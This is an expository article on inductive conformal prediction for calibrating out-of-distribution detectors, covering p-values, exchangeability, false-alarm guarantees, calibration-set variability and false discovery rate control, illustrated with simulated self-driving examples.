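# Inductive conformal prediction for out-of-distribution detection, with scores from variational autoencoders and nearest neighbours

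## Why does an out-of-distribution detector need calibration?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is meant to flag inputs that come from a different distribution from a machine-learning model's training data. It gives each input a nonconformity score, which is larger for stranger inputs, but someone still has to decide how large a score should raise an alarm. Inductive conformal prediction, a statistical procedure for deciding when a measurement is unusual enough to act on, does this by ranking the new score among the scores of normal examples that weren't used to build the detector. Under one assumption about the data, this limits how often normal inputs set off the alarm, however the score is computed.

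### Errors without a warning

A neural network's test results measure only how well it does on inputs like those it learned from, called in-distribution inputs. Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2022) point out in *Variational Autoencoder for Classification and Regression for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a training set is necessarily incomplete. A network in real use will therefore sooner or later meet inputs unlike any in its training set. In one of their examples, a network that has learned to read black-and-white handwritten digits is very likely to misread a coloured one, even though colour doesn't change which digit it is.

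The consequences can be worse than a misread digit. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) simulates an emergency stop, in which a car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approaches a stationary car about 100 metres ahead. One network estimates the distance from camera images, and a second uses that estimate and the car's speed to brake, aiming to stop between 1 and 3 metres short. The simulator sets rain on a scale from 0 to 100, and all 8,160 training images came from the range 0 to 20. The distance network works well within that range. Its average error was 0.56 metres on test images and 0.54 metres on training images, and in one run the car stopped 1.98 metres from the obstacle.

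In another run, the rain level rose above 20 after two seconds. The error in the estimated distance grew to almost 11 metres, and the car hit the one in front. Rain in this simulator affects only the camera image, not the road's grip, so the crash was due entirely to the camera network. The network outputs only a distance, so nothing in its output could show that the estimate was wrong.

A classifier attaches a probability to its answer, but Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a very common type, almost always give high-confidence answers far from their training data. These networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and compute a linear function, plus a constant, within each. A straight line leading away from the data eventually enters a region that it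 never leaves. From there on, the class scores change at a constant rate, the gap between the leading class and the others generally widens without limit, and the leading class's probability approaches 1. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proved that adding one extra class to the network keeps confidence from growing arbitrarily high. This helps with very distant inputs, but a frame of heavy rain may not be one, because its pixel values lie in the same limited range as those of any other photograph.

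### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Engineers therefore often add a separate detector that scores the inputs. Different detectors use different scales. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors for agents that learn by trial and error. One of the scores is a squared distance from the average normal state, another is the negative logarithm of an estimated density, and a third is the variance among the predictions of several models. A score of 12 might indicate an unusual input with one detector and a normal input with another. Even with a single detector, a score of 12 is hard to interpret without knowing what scores normal inputs receive.

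*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) reports that people often pick the threshold by intuition or by looking at a plot. They then cannot say how often the detector will flag normal inputs by mistake. Somebody has to investigate every false alarm, and people who receive too many stop trusting the system. In a car, an alarm may hand control to a human or to a backup controller, and a car that did this every few minutes in fine weather would be of little use.

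Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags an in-distribution input. The detection rate, which statisticians call power, is the probability that it flags an OOD input. Suppose four normal images score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four OOD images score 4, 5, 7 and 8. A threshold of 3.5 flags every OOD image and one normal image, so on this small sample the detection rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is 25%. A threshold of 6.5 gives no false alarms but misses half the OOD images.

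Researchers usually compare detectors without choosing a threshold. They vary the threshold across its whole range and plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Benchmarks report the area under that curve, or AUROC, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random normal one (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023, *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*). Perfect separation gives 1, and a useless score gives 0.5. In the example above, the OOD image has the higher score in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. If all eight scores were multiplied by a thousand, the AUROC would still be 0.875, but the threshold of 3.5 would flag everything. AUROC depends only on the order of the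 scores, so it can't be used to set the threshold.

It can also hide large differences at the threshold that matters. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested two existing detectors, ODIN and SNGP, with networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They set each detector's threshold so that 5% of normal images raised an alarm, then counted how many images from three other collections each detector missed.

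| OOD images | ODIN: AUROC | ODIN: missed | SNGP: AUROC | SNGP: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (objects) | 99.1% | 4.3% | 97.4% | 14.1% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 97.9% | 11.4% | 99.1% | 5.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.9% | 50.9% | 99.1% | 5.0% |

At this threshold ODIN missed half of the house numbers, even though its AUROC was almost 90%. The false-alarm rate was 5% in every row because it depends only on how normal images score. An engineer can therefore calibrate a detector by measuring scores on normal data, without knowing what unusual inputs it will receive later.

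Tuning the threshold on a sample of OOD inputs gives up this advantage. The same researchers also chose thresholds with the help of CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different kinds of object. The detectors then missed fewer OOD images, but their false alarm rates, which no one had set in advance, rose to 19.6% for ODIN and 16.2% for SNGP. Miss rates measured on one set of OOD inputs can also be misleading. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) describes a detector with a reported miss rate of 4.98% on OOD images in an ImageNet benchmark and a miss rate of 35.32% on held-out data.

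(That work calls the share of missed OOD inputs the "false positive rate". Other authors use the same phrase for false alarms, since the field has never agreed on which class is the positive one. Two papers can therefore report a "false positive rate at 95%" and mean different things.)

### The alarm as a statistical test

Statisticians treat this kind of decision as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis, a default assumption that stands unless the data count strongly against it, is that the new input is in-distribution. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) states this as the new input following the same distribution as the calibration set, the normal examples held back for comparison. Conformal methods use the conformal p-value to measure how rarely an input would score this high if the hypothesis were true. They pool the new score with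 the calibration scores, and the p-value is the share of the pool at least as large as the new score. If the p-value is at or below a limit fixed in advance, the detector rejects the hypothesis and flags the input.

That limit, the significance level ε, is the false-alarm rate the user will accept. A sensible value depends on the application. The simulated car above processes 20 images a second, so a false-alarm rate of 5%, a conventional choice in statistics, would give it an average of one false alarm per second in ordinary weather. Even 0.1% would mean one every 50 seconds. Laxhammar and Falkman note in *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories* that a higher ε makes a detector more likely to catch true anomalies but also more likely to raise false alarms. Calibration doesn't remove this trade-off, but it lets the user choose ε knowing what false-alarm rate to expect.

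An alarm is evidence that an input is OOD, but not proof. Cai and Koutsoukos give three possible explanations for one: the input is OOD, it is a rare but legitimate example from the training distribution, or the data were never independent draws from one distribution. The absence of an alarm proves even less, because calibration controls only the false-alarm rate, and a good detection rate requires a good score. If the score were a random number unrelated to the image, a detector with ε at 5% would flag about 5% of normal inputs, as guaranteed, but also only about 5% of OOD inputs, so it would be worthless.

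### Exchangeability

The guarantee about false alarms assumes that the examples are exchangeable. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2008) defines a series of examples as exchangeable if, whatever values turn up, every order of those values is equally likely. Formally, rearranging the examples leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged.

The photographs in a well-shuffled pile are exchangeable. If three are dealt, their six possible orders are equally likely, so the third photograph is no more likely than the first to be the strangest. Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeability does not require independence. If exactly one photograph in the pile is blurred, the draws are not independent, because drawing it first means that all the rest are sharp. They are still exchangeable, because the blurred photograph is equally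 likely to turn up at any position.

Consecutive video frames are not exchangeable, because some orders are far more likely than others. In the successful braking run, the gap to the other car shrank from 97.56 metres to 1.98 over 140 frames. In reverse order, the same frames would show a car speeding backwards away from the obstacle, and in random order they would show it jumping about the road. Both are much less likely than the order that occurred. Each frame also closely resembles the one before it, so if one frame gets a high score, the next probably will too. Video therefore needs separate treatment.

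For an OOD detector, the calibration examples and the new input must be jointly exchangeable. Shuffling the calibration set does not ensure this if the new input came from a different process. Cai and Koutsoukos made their calibration set of 2,040 images by running the simulator with the same random settings for speed, distance and rain used for the training images. A new image from light rain, taken at random from another such run, could plausibly swap places with any of them. The test is meant to detect images that could not, such as one from a downpour.

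### Origins

Conformal prediction grew out of work in the late 1990s by Alex Gammerman, Vladimir Vapnik, Vladimir Vovk and Craig Saunders. Its original purpose was to attach a reliable level of confidence to predictions, for instance by producing a set of labels that contains the right one 95% of the time. The early versions were slow because they repeated all the computations for every new example. In 2002, Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues introduced the inductive form in *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression*. It splits the data into a proper training set, used once to fit the model, and a calibration set. This made the method far faster, with a small loss in the quality of the confidence values. In their tests on Boston house prices, intervals designed to contain the true price at least 95% of the time did so more than 97% of the time.

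Conformal methods moved from prediction to raising alarms in maritime surveillance, where an unexpected stop or a departure from the usual route may indicate smuggling or a coming collision. Laxhammar and Falkman (2010) applied the conformal method to ship traffic in *Conformal prediction for distribution-independent anomaly detection in streaming vessel data*. They later combined their detector with the faster inductive form, and named the result inductive conformal anomaly detection (ICAD) in their 2015 article, *Inductive conformal anomaly detection for sequential detection of anomalous sub-trajectories*. Conformal detectors of that period typically scored an example by its distance to its nearest neighbours or by the estimated density of the data around it. Nearest-neighbour scoring requires storing the training data, and density estimation becomes very hard with inputs as large as camera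 images. In 2020 Cai and Koutsoukos used deep networks to compute the score instead, including a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a few hidden variables and rebuilds it from them. Cai and colleagues credit that paper as the first to do so within this framework, and by 2022 they could list several successors built on other networks.

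## How does inductive conformal prediction turn a score into a decision?

Inductive conformal prediction handles variational autoencoder scores and nearest-neighbour distances the same way, even though the numbers are very different. It needs a set of normal examples, a way to score them and a significance level ε.

1. Split the normal examples at random into a proper training set and a calibration set of n examples.
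2. Fit the nonconformity score on the proper training set alone, and don't change it afterwards.
3. Compute the score of every calibration example and store the n results.
4. When a new input arrives, compute its score with the same function.
5. Count the calibration scores that are at least as large as the new one, and compute the conformal p-value:

   p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score) / (n + 1)

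6. Flag the input if p is at most ε.

All the steps up to and including storing the calibration scores happen before the detector goes into use. For the emergency-braking car, Cai and Koutsoukos reused the distance network's training images as the proper training set and collected the 2,040 calibration images afterwards. They sorted the calibration scores in advance, so the car only has to look up where a new score falls in the sorted list. A detector can also be fitted long before it is calibrated. The software that Hennhöfer and colleagues describe can calibrate a detector that is already in service, given normal data that was not used to train it.

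For a given ε, the detector flags every input whose score exceeds a fixed threshold. With 2,040 calibration scores and ε at 5%, p is at most ε exactly when no more than 101 calibration scores are at least as large as the new one, so the threshold is the 102nd-largest calibration score. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the general rule that the threshold is the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores, where k is (1 − ε)(n + 1) rounded up.

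The p-value is still useful because, unlike a raw score, it means the same thing for every detector. A p-value of 0.02 means that about 2% of the calibration scores were at least as large as the new score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) shows that, apart from a small correction, the p-value is the false-alarm rate the detector would have had on the calibration set with its threshold at the new score.

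### An example with 19 calibration scores

Suppose an engineer has 19 calibration images and sets ε at 5%. The highest calibration score is 6.1 and the next is 5.5. A new image scores 6.4. No calibration score is that large, so p = 1/20 = 0.05, and the detector flags the image. Another image scores 5.9. One calibration score is larger, so p = 2/20 = 0.10, and the detector accepts it. The detector therefore flags an image only if it scores higher than all 19 calibration images. A normal image will do so one time in 20, because each of the 20 images (the new one and the 19 for calibration) is equally likely to have the highest score.

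With n calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). With 18 calibration images it would be 1/19, or about 5.3%, so a detector with ε at 5% would never flag anything, even though its false-alarm rate of zero would satisfy the guarantee. To be able to flag anything, a detector needs at least 99 calibration examples with ε at 1%, and at least 999 with ε at 0.1%.

### Why the false-alarm rate stays within ε

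Suppose the new input is in-distribution and exchangeable with the n calibration examples, and that no two of their scores are equal. The detector applies the same fixed function to all n + 1 inputs, so their scores are exchangeable too.

By exchangeability, each of the n + 1 scores is equally likely to be the new input's. The new score therefore has probability 1/(n + 1) of holding each rank, from largest to smallest. If it is the r-th largest, then r − 1 calibration scores exceed it, and the formula gives p = r/(n + 1). The p-value is thus equally likely to be any of 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), …, 1, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) note in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*.

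The detector flags the input when r is at most ε(n + 1). Writing ⌊ ⌋ for rounding down, ⌊ε(n + 1)⌋ of the n + 1 ranks meet this condition, so

false-alarm rate = ⌊ε(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

The rate falls short of ε by less than 1/(n + 1). With 2,040 calibration images and ε at 5%, the rate is 102/2,041, or 4.998%. The proof holds for any n, whatever the distribution of the images or the quality of the score.

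Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive the p-value from a permutation test, which compares a result with the results from every reordering of the data. There are (n + 1)! ways to order n + 1 scores, and each score comes last in n! of them. The fraction of orders whose last score is at least as large as the observed one therefore equals the fraction of the n + 1 scores that are at least that large, which is the formula in step 5.

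The probability in this guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as new inputs, so a detector with one particular calibration set may have a somewhat higher or lower false alarm rate. Shafer and Vovk similarly note that a 95% confidence level for a prediction describes the procedure before anyone has seen the data. The p-value is also not the probability that an input is normal, which depends on how common OOD inputs are. If they are very rare, an input with p = 0.02 might still be almost certainly normal.

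### Ties

Tied scores make the ranks ambiguous, but the guarantee still holds. Suppose that m of the n + 1 pooled examples would each get a p-value of at most ε if they were the new input. The lowest-scoring of these m examples has a p-value of at least m/(n + 1), because all m, including itself, score at least that high. That p-value is also at most ε, so m/(n + 1) can't exceed ε. The new input is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 examples, so the probability that it is one of the m is m/(n + 1), which is at most ε.

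Ties make the detector less likely to raise an alarm, because the formula counts an equal score as if it were larger. If every input has the same score, p is always 1 and the detector never raises an alarm. If the formula counted only strictly larger scores, that constant score would give every input a p-value of 1/(n + 1), and a detector with ε at 5% would flag everything once it had 19 or more calibration examples.

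Ties between the new score and a calibration score are rare when a network computes scores to many decimal places, but common when scores are small whole numbers, such as counts. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the false-alarm rate falls short of ε by at most 1/(n + 1) plus the probability of such a tie. Breaking ties at random removes the second term.

### Keeping the calibration set separate

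The proof assumes that the new input and the calibration examples are interchangeable once the score is fixed. This assumption fails if the score was built using the calibration examples but not the new input.

Calibrating on the training images saves data but tends to make normal inputs raise too many alarms. If the score is the distance to the nearest stored training image, every training image is at distance zero from itself, so all the calibration scores are zero. Almost any new image, however ordinary, is at some positive distance and raises an alarm. The effect is usually milder with a neural network, which tends to fit its own training images better than new ones, so the calibration scores are still too low.

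Choosing between trained models can cause a similar problem. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe someone who has two models and keeps the one with the smaller error on the calibration set. The guarantee no longer holds because the choice depends on the calibration data, even though neither model was trained on it.

Suppose two detectors give unrelated scores, each spread evenly between 0 and 1 for normal images. With 19 calibration images and ε at 5%, each detector's threshold is its highest calibration score. An engineer who keeps the detector with the lower threshold, hoping to catch more out-of-distribution images, gets a false-alarm rate of 7.4% instead of 5%. The engineer can avoid this increase by making all such choices on the proper training set, or on a third set of normal data, before computing any calibration scores.

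The proper training set has no similar restriction. It can even come from a different source than the calibration set, provided that the calibration examples and the new input are exchangeable given the training set. For example, a score from a network trained on photographs of another city would still give the promised false-alarm rate if the calibration images came from the city where the car drives. However, the score might be poor, in which case the detector would miss more OOD inputs.

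### The missing ones

Cai and Koutsoukos give the formula without the 1 added to the numerator and to the denominator, as do Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their p-value is the number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score, divided by n. The corrected version is older than both papers. Novello and colleagues trace it to the 2002 work by Papadopoulos and others that introduced the inductive method.

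Without the ones added to the numerator and denominator, an input that scores higher than every calibration example gets a p-value of zero, and the detector flags it however small ε is. With 19 calibration images, a normal input scores that high one time in 20. An engineer who set ε at 1% would get a false-alarm rate of 5%, and lowering ε to one in a million would not reduce it. The corrected formula never raises an alarm at either setting, because its smallest possible p-value with 19 examples is 5%.

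In general, the uncorrected false-alarm rate is (⌊εn⌋ + 1)/(n + 1). It either equals the corrected rate or exceeds it by 1/(n + 1), so the error shrinks as the calibration set grows. The table compares the two rates for scores without ties and a detector that flags every input with p at most ε. The middle value of n, 127, is the number of calibration images in Cai and Koutsoukos's second experiment, on painted road markings that mislead a self-driving car.

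| Calibration examples (n) | ε | False-alarm rate with the added ones | False-alarm rate without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 5.00% | 5.00% |
| 19 | 1% | 0% | 5.00% |
| 127 | 1% | 0.78% | 1.56% |
| 2,040 | 5% | 5.00% | 5.05% |
| 2,040 | 1% | 0.98% | 1.03% |
| 2,040 | 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.15% |

With about 2,000 calibration examples, the difference is negligible at the usual levels of 5% and 1%. At 0.1%, the uncorrected rate is 1.5 times the corrected one, because only about two calibration scores lie above the threshold, so one extra rank matters. Uncorrected p-values can also be zero. Both of these systems combine many p-values by multiplying terms that contain each p-value raised to a negative power, so a single zero makes the product infinite. Adding the ones prevents this and has no drawback.

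A reversed inequality is a more serious mistake, and tests on normal data won't reveal it. Bates and colleagues use scores that are small for outliers, so they count the calibration scores that are no larger than the new one. Novello and colleagues adapt their formula to scores that are large for OOD inputs, but print it with the inequality in its original direction. A later formula in the same paper has the right direction. A detector built from the misprinted version would flag the most ordinary inputs and accept the strangest. Its false-alarm rate would still be at most ε, because the proof also works when the ranking starts from the smallest score. Testing the detector on a few obviously strange inputs would expose the error.

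### Coverage

The detector accepts the region of inputs whose scores are no higher than the threshold. A new normal input falls inside this region with probability at least 1 − ε. Statisticians call this probability coverage. It equals one minus the false-alarm rate, so the false-alarm rate is at most ε. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) presents outlier detection this way, as a variant of conformal prediction with the threshold computed as usual.

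The usual form of conformal prediction produces a set of labels instead. Suppose a network reads handwritten digits. For each digit from 0 to 9, the method scores how badly that label fits the image, then computes a p-value by comparing this score with the scores of calibration images paired with their correct labels. It keeps every label whose p-value is above ε. A clear image might get the set {3} and a smudged one {3, 8}. If the new image and its true label are exchangeable with the calibration pairs, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε. The detector uses the same ranking, but its region contains images rather than possible labels for one image.

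A normal image, such as a smudged 3, can have a large label set, so a large set is not a sign that the image is OOD. An empty set is more suspicious, because it means that no label fits. But Shafer and Vovk point out that a valid 95% method can also return an empty set for a normal example. That prediction is certainly wrong, and it counts towards the 5% of errors that the method allows.

Neither kind of coverage is guaranteed for OOD inputs. If the digit reader is given a photograph of a shoe, no digit is correct, but the set may still contain a single label, because networks can assign very high confidence to images unlike their training data. The detector's region may also contain any share of the OOD images.

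### Full conformal prediction

The original method, full conformal prediction, has no separate calibration set. It adds each new input to all the normal data, refits the score on the enlarged set and recomputes every example's score. It then ranks the new input's score among the others as before.

Refitting the score with the new input included avoids the problem of calibrating on training data. All the examples, old and new, influence the score in the same way, so their scores remain exchangeable. This requires a symmetric score, one that doesn't depend on the order of the examples it was fitted to. Inductive conformal prediction doesn't require symmetry, because its score is already fixed when calibration begins.

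The full method uses the data more efficiently, which matters most with few examples. Suppose there are only 20 normal examples. If 10 go to fitting and 10 to calibration, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 9%, so the detector can't flag anything at ε = 5%. The full method ranks the new input against all 20 examples, so the smallest p-value is 1/21, or about 4.8%, and it can flag an input. It also fits the score to twice as much data. But because the new input takes part in the fitting, a very flexible model might learn to reproduce an OOD input well and give it a low score.

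Full conformal prediction is impractical for camera images because it repeats the whole training run for each new picture. Cai and Koutsoukos trained their variational autoencoder for 350 passes through the training images, and their simulated car takes a new picture every 50 milliseconds. They also describe an even more demanding version, in which each example's score compares it with all the others but not with itself. With their 10,200 training and calibration images, that version would require training 10,201 autoencoders per picture. When predicting labels, the full method must also refit the model once for every possible label, but OOD detection doesn't require this.

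Cross-conformal methods divide the normal data into, say, ten parts and fit the detector ten times, each time leaving out one part and scoring it with the resulting model. Every example then gets a score from a model that wasn't trained on it, so all the examples can be used for calibration. Hennhöfer and colleagues report that these methods give finer p-values than a single split but need more computation, and that their guarantees vary by method and are not equivalent to the exact guarantee for a single split.

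## How far can one calibration set be trusted?

The false-alarm guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that could have been drawn, but an engineer uses only one. If the images in that set happen to score unusually low, the threshold will be too low, and the detector will raise too many false alarms for as long as it uses that threshold.

### How much the false-alarm rate varies

An exact formula gives the size of this effect when the scores are continuous and the normal examples are independent draws from one distribution. The detector flags every input that scores above the k-th largest calibration score, where k is ε(n + 1) rounded down.

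Each calibration image has a corresponding number between 0 and 1, the share of all normal images that score higher than it does. An image with a typical score gets about 0.5, and one outscored by only 2% of normal images gets 0.02. For randomly drawn images, these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whichever scoring method is used. The detector's false-alarm rate is the share of normal images that outscore the k-th largest calibration score, so it is the k-th smallest of these n random numbers.

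For that number to be close to x, k − 1 of the others must lie below x and the remaining n − k above it. The probability density at x is therefore proportional to x^(k−1) (1 − x)^(n−k). Statisticians call this the Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Its mean is k/(n + 1), the average false-alarm rate derived earlier, and its variance is

k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)).

With 99 calibration images and ε at 5%, k is 5. Across calibration sets, the false-alarm rate has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. About 44% of these sets give a rate above 5%, and about one in 40 gives a rate above 10%. With 2,040 images, as in Cai and Koutsoukos's braking experiment, the standard deviation is about 0.5 points.

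A smaller ε needs more data. Bates and colleagues note that the spread in the false-alarm rate across calibration sets, as a fraction of ε, is roughly proportional to 1/√(nε). With 2,040 images and ε = 0.1%, the threshold is the second-largest calibration score, and the standard deviation of the false-alarm rate is about 70% of its mean. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a study of language-model classifiers, tested ε = 1% with 100 legitimate examples. It found that the average false-alarm rate was below the target, but the rate for individual calibration sets could exceed it. It recommends at least 1,000 examples. For prediction intervals, *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) also found much more variation with 100 calibration points than with 1,000.

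The Beta formula requires independent examples, while the average guarantee requires only exchangeability, as Angelopoulos and colleagues stress. If 2,040 images came from only 20 drives, images from the same drive would resemble one another, and the set might be little better than a much smaller one. Full conformal prediction, which refits the score for each new input, has no comparable guarantee even with independent data. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an artificial score with which, with probability close to ε, the method errs on every later input, although its average error rate is still at most ε.

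### Guarantees for a single calibration set

An engineer with one calibration set can ask for a two-parameter guarantee, which Vovk (2018) defines for prediction sets in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. For a detector, the guarantee means that with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, the false-alarm rate is at most E.

An ordinary conformal detector already satisfies this for some E above ε. Its false-alarm rate exceeds E only if fewer than k calibration images fall among the highest-scoring fraction E of normal images. The number that do so follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability E. The guarantee therefore holds whenever the probability of fewer than k successes is at most δ. Vovk also gives a simpler but cruder bound:

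E = ε + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

With 99 images, ε at 5% and δ at 10%, the crude bound is 15.8%, while the binomial calculation gives 7.9%.

An engineer who wants the false-alarm rate itself to stay at or below 5% can run the detector at a stricter setting. The table shows the binomial results for δ = 10%, and its last column gives the largest usable setting that keeps this rate at or below 5% for at least 90% of calibration sets.

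| Calibration examples | Standard deviation at ε = 5% | Rate that 90% of sets stay below | Setting needed to stay below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2.2 points | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| 999 | 0.7 points | 5.9% | 4.1% |
| 2,040 | 0.5 points | 5.6% | 4.4% |

The stricter setting lowers the detection rate. With 99 images, the threshold rises from the fifth-largest calibration score to the second-largest, so the detector misses any OOD input that scores between them.

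These bounds apply to one ε chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues construct calibration-conditional p-values, which are safe at every threshold at once. An ordinary p-value of i/(n + 1) corresponds to a threshold at the i-th largest calibration score, where the true false-alarm rate is the i-th smallest of n random numbers. Bates and colleagues choose limits b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the i-th smallest number is at most bᵢ for every i. They replace each p-value i/(n + 1) with bᵢ.

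With 1,000 calibration examples and δ at 10%, this adjustment raises the smallest p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046, and a p-value of 0.025 to 0.0377. A detector with ε at 3% would therefore flag an input with a p-value of 0.025 before the adjustment but not after it. A simpler bound would add the same amount, about 0.039, to every p-value, so a detector with ε at 1% could never raise an alarm.

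The limits in this example come from the generalized Simes inequality. They are tight for very small p-values but loose for larger ones. A detector with a nominal ε of 5% behaves as if ε were at most about 3.75%, however large the calibration set. Bates and colleagues therefore prefer limits computed by simulation, which are equally tight for the smallest p-values and tighter for larger ones.

### Groups of normal inputs

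A detector with the right overall false-alarm rate can still raise far too many false alarms on some kinds of normal input. Suppose 90% of a car's normal images are taken during the day and 10% at night, and dark images tend to score higher. False-alarm rates of 1% by day and 41% at night average 5% overall, so the 5% guarantee holds even though the detector is almost unusable at night.

Vovk's remedy is to compare each new input only with calibration examples from its own group:

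p = (1 + number of calibration scores in the group at least as large as the new score) / (1 + number of calibration examples in the group)

The earlier proof then applies to each group, because the night images are exchangeable among themselves. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most ε both by day and by night. The engineer must define the groups without using the calibration data, and the detector needs each new image's group as an input, which could come from a clock.

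Calibrating each group separately takes more data. With ε at 5%, the detector can never raise an alarm for a group with fewer than 19 calibration examples. If 204 of the 2,040 calibration images were taken at night, the night-time false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for the full set. The threshold for night images also rises, so the detector will miss more OOD images at night than it did with a single threshold.

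A useful detector can't guarantee that it will accept every individual normal image with probability at least 1 − ε. Both Vovk and Angelopoulos et al. prove the equivalent result for prediction sets, and the same argument works for detectors. If one normal image in a trillion were a particular photograph of a shoe, the detector would have to accept that photograph with probability at least 1 − ε. But the calibration set would almost certainly not contain the photograph, so the detector would have to accept it about as often even if it never occurred among normal images. The same is true of every other picture, so the detection rate could be no higher than about ε.

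### When OOD inputs are rare

Even with a low false-alarm rate, most alarms can be false. Suppose one input in 1,000 is OOD, the false-alarm rate ε is 5% and the detector catches 90% of OOD inputs. Out of a million inputs, it correctly flags 900 of the 1,000 OOD ones and wrongly flags 49,950 of the 999,000 normal ones, so fewer than 2% of the alarms are real. Lowering ε to 0.1% would raise that share to 47% if the detection rate stayed at 90%, but a stricter threshold usually catches fewer OOD inputs.

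The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, counting the share as zero when there are no alarms. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe it as the fraction of investigation effort wasted. The FDR is an average, so the share in any one batch may be higher. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* bounds the share itself.

The usual way to control the FDR is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For a batch of m inputs and a target FDR of q, it works as follows.

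1. Compute the p-value of every input and sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the j-th smallest p-value with the limit jq/m, for every j from 1 to m.
3. Find the largest j whose p-value is at or below its limit, and flag the j inputs with the smallest p-values. If there is no such j, flag nothing.

Suppose a batch of ten inputs has p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.035, 0.038, 0.07, 0.09, 0.34, 0.48, 0.77 and 0.93, and q is 0.1. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on up to 0.1. The third p-value is above its limit of 0.03, but the fourth is below its limit of 0.04, and no later one meets its limit. The procedure therefore flags the first four inputs, including the third. Flagging every input with a p-value of at most 0.1 would have flagged six.

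The limits come from estimating the number of false alarms. If nearly all m inputs are normal, a p-value threshold of t produces about mt false alarms. At t = jq/m, that is about jq, or a fraction q of the j alarms. The procedure needs the whole batch before it can flag any input, so it is better suited to checking a day's recordings than to monitoring a moving car.

### P-values from a shared calibration set

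The p-values in a batch are not independent, because they are all computed from the same calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new input tends to get a smaller p-value. Bates and colleagues show that the p-values of any two normal inputs have a correlation of exactly 1/(n + 2) when the scores are continuous.

The correlation between two p-values from the same calibration set is tiny, but its effect can add up over many inputs. Fisher's combination test, which checks whether a whole batch is normal, sums −2 ln p over the batch and compares the total with the distribution it would have if the p-values were independent. Bates and colleagues calculate that when a large batch has three times as many inputs as the calibration set, this test, at a nominal level of 5%, wrongly rejects an entirely normal batch 20.5% of the time. For the worst tenth of calibration sets,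 the rate is at least 71.7%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is still valid because the dependence is positive. A high p-value for one normal input suggests that the calibration scores are high, which makes high p-values more likely for the other inputs. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the procedure controls the FDR under a formal version of this condition, called positive regression dependence on a subset. Bates and colleagues later proved that conformal p-values satisfy this condition if the scores are continuous and the normal inputs are independent of one another and of the data used to build the detector.

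The FDR is then at most q times the share of the batch that is normal. If 90% of the inputs are normal and q is 10%, the FDR is at most 9%. Storey's correction uses up this slack by estimating the normal share from the number of large p-values and relaxing the limits accordingly. Bates and colleagues proved that this also keeps the FDR within q. (P-values weighted to allow for changes in normal data may lack the same protection, and *Almost Controlled* (2026) gives examples in which the FDR slightly exceeds its target.)

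In a simulated physics search, *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) applied the procedure to 200 candidate regions with one shared calibration set. Ten regions contained a signal. At a target FDR of 10%, the cutoff fell just past those ten.

### The smallest possible p-value

With n calibration examples, a conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), which limits what the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can detect. To flag a single input among 1,000 at a target false discovery rate of 0.1, the procedure needs a p-value of at most 0.1/1,000, or 0.0001. This requires at least 9,999 calibration examples, however strange the input is.

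Several OOD inputs in the same batch are easier to detect than one, because the p-value limit rises with the number of inputs flagged. With 2,040 calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.00049. In a batch of 1,000, the limit is 0.0004 for four flagged inputs and 0.0005 for five, so the procedure flags either no inputs or at least five. If four inputs score higher than every calibration image and the rest look ordinary, it flags none.

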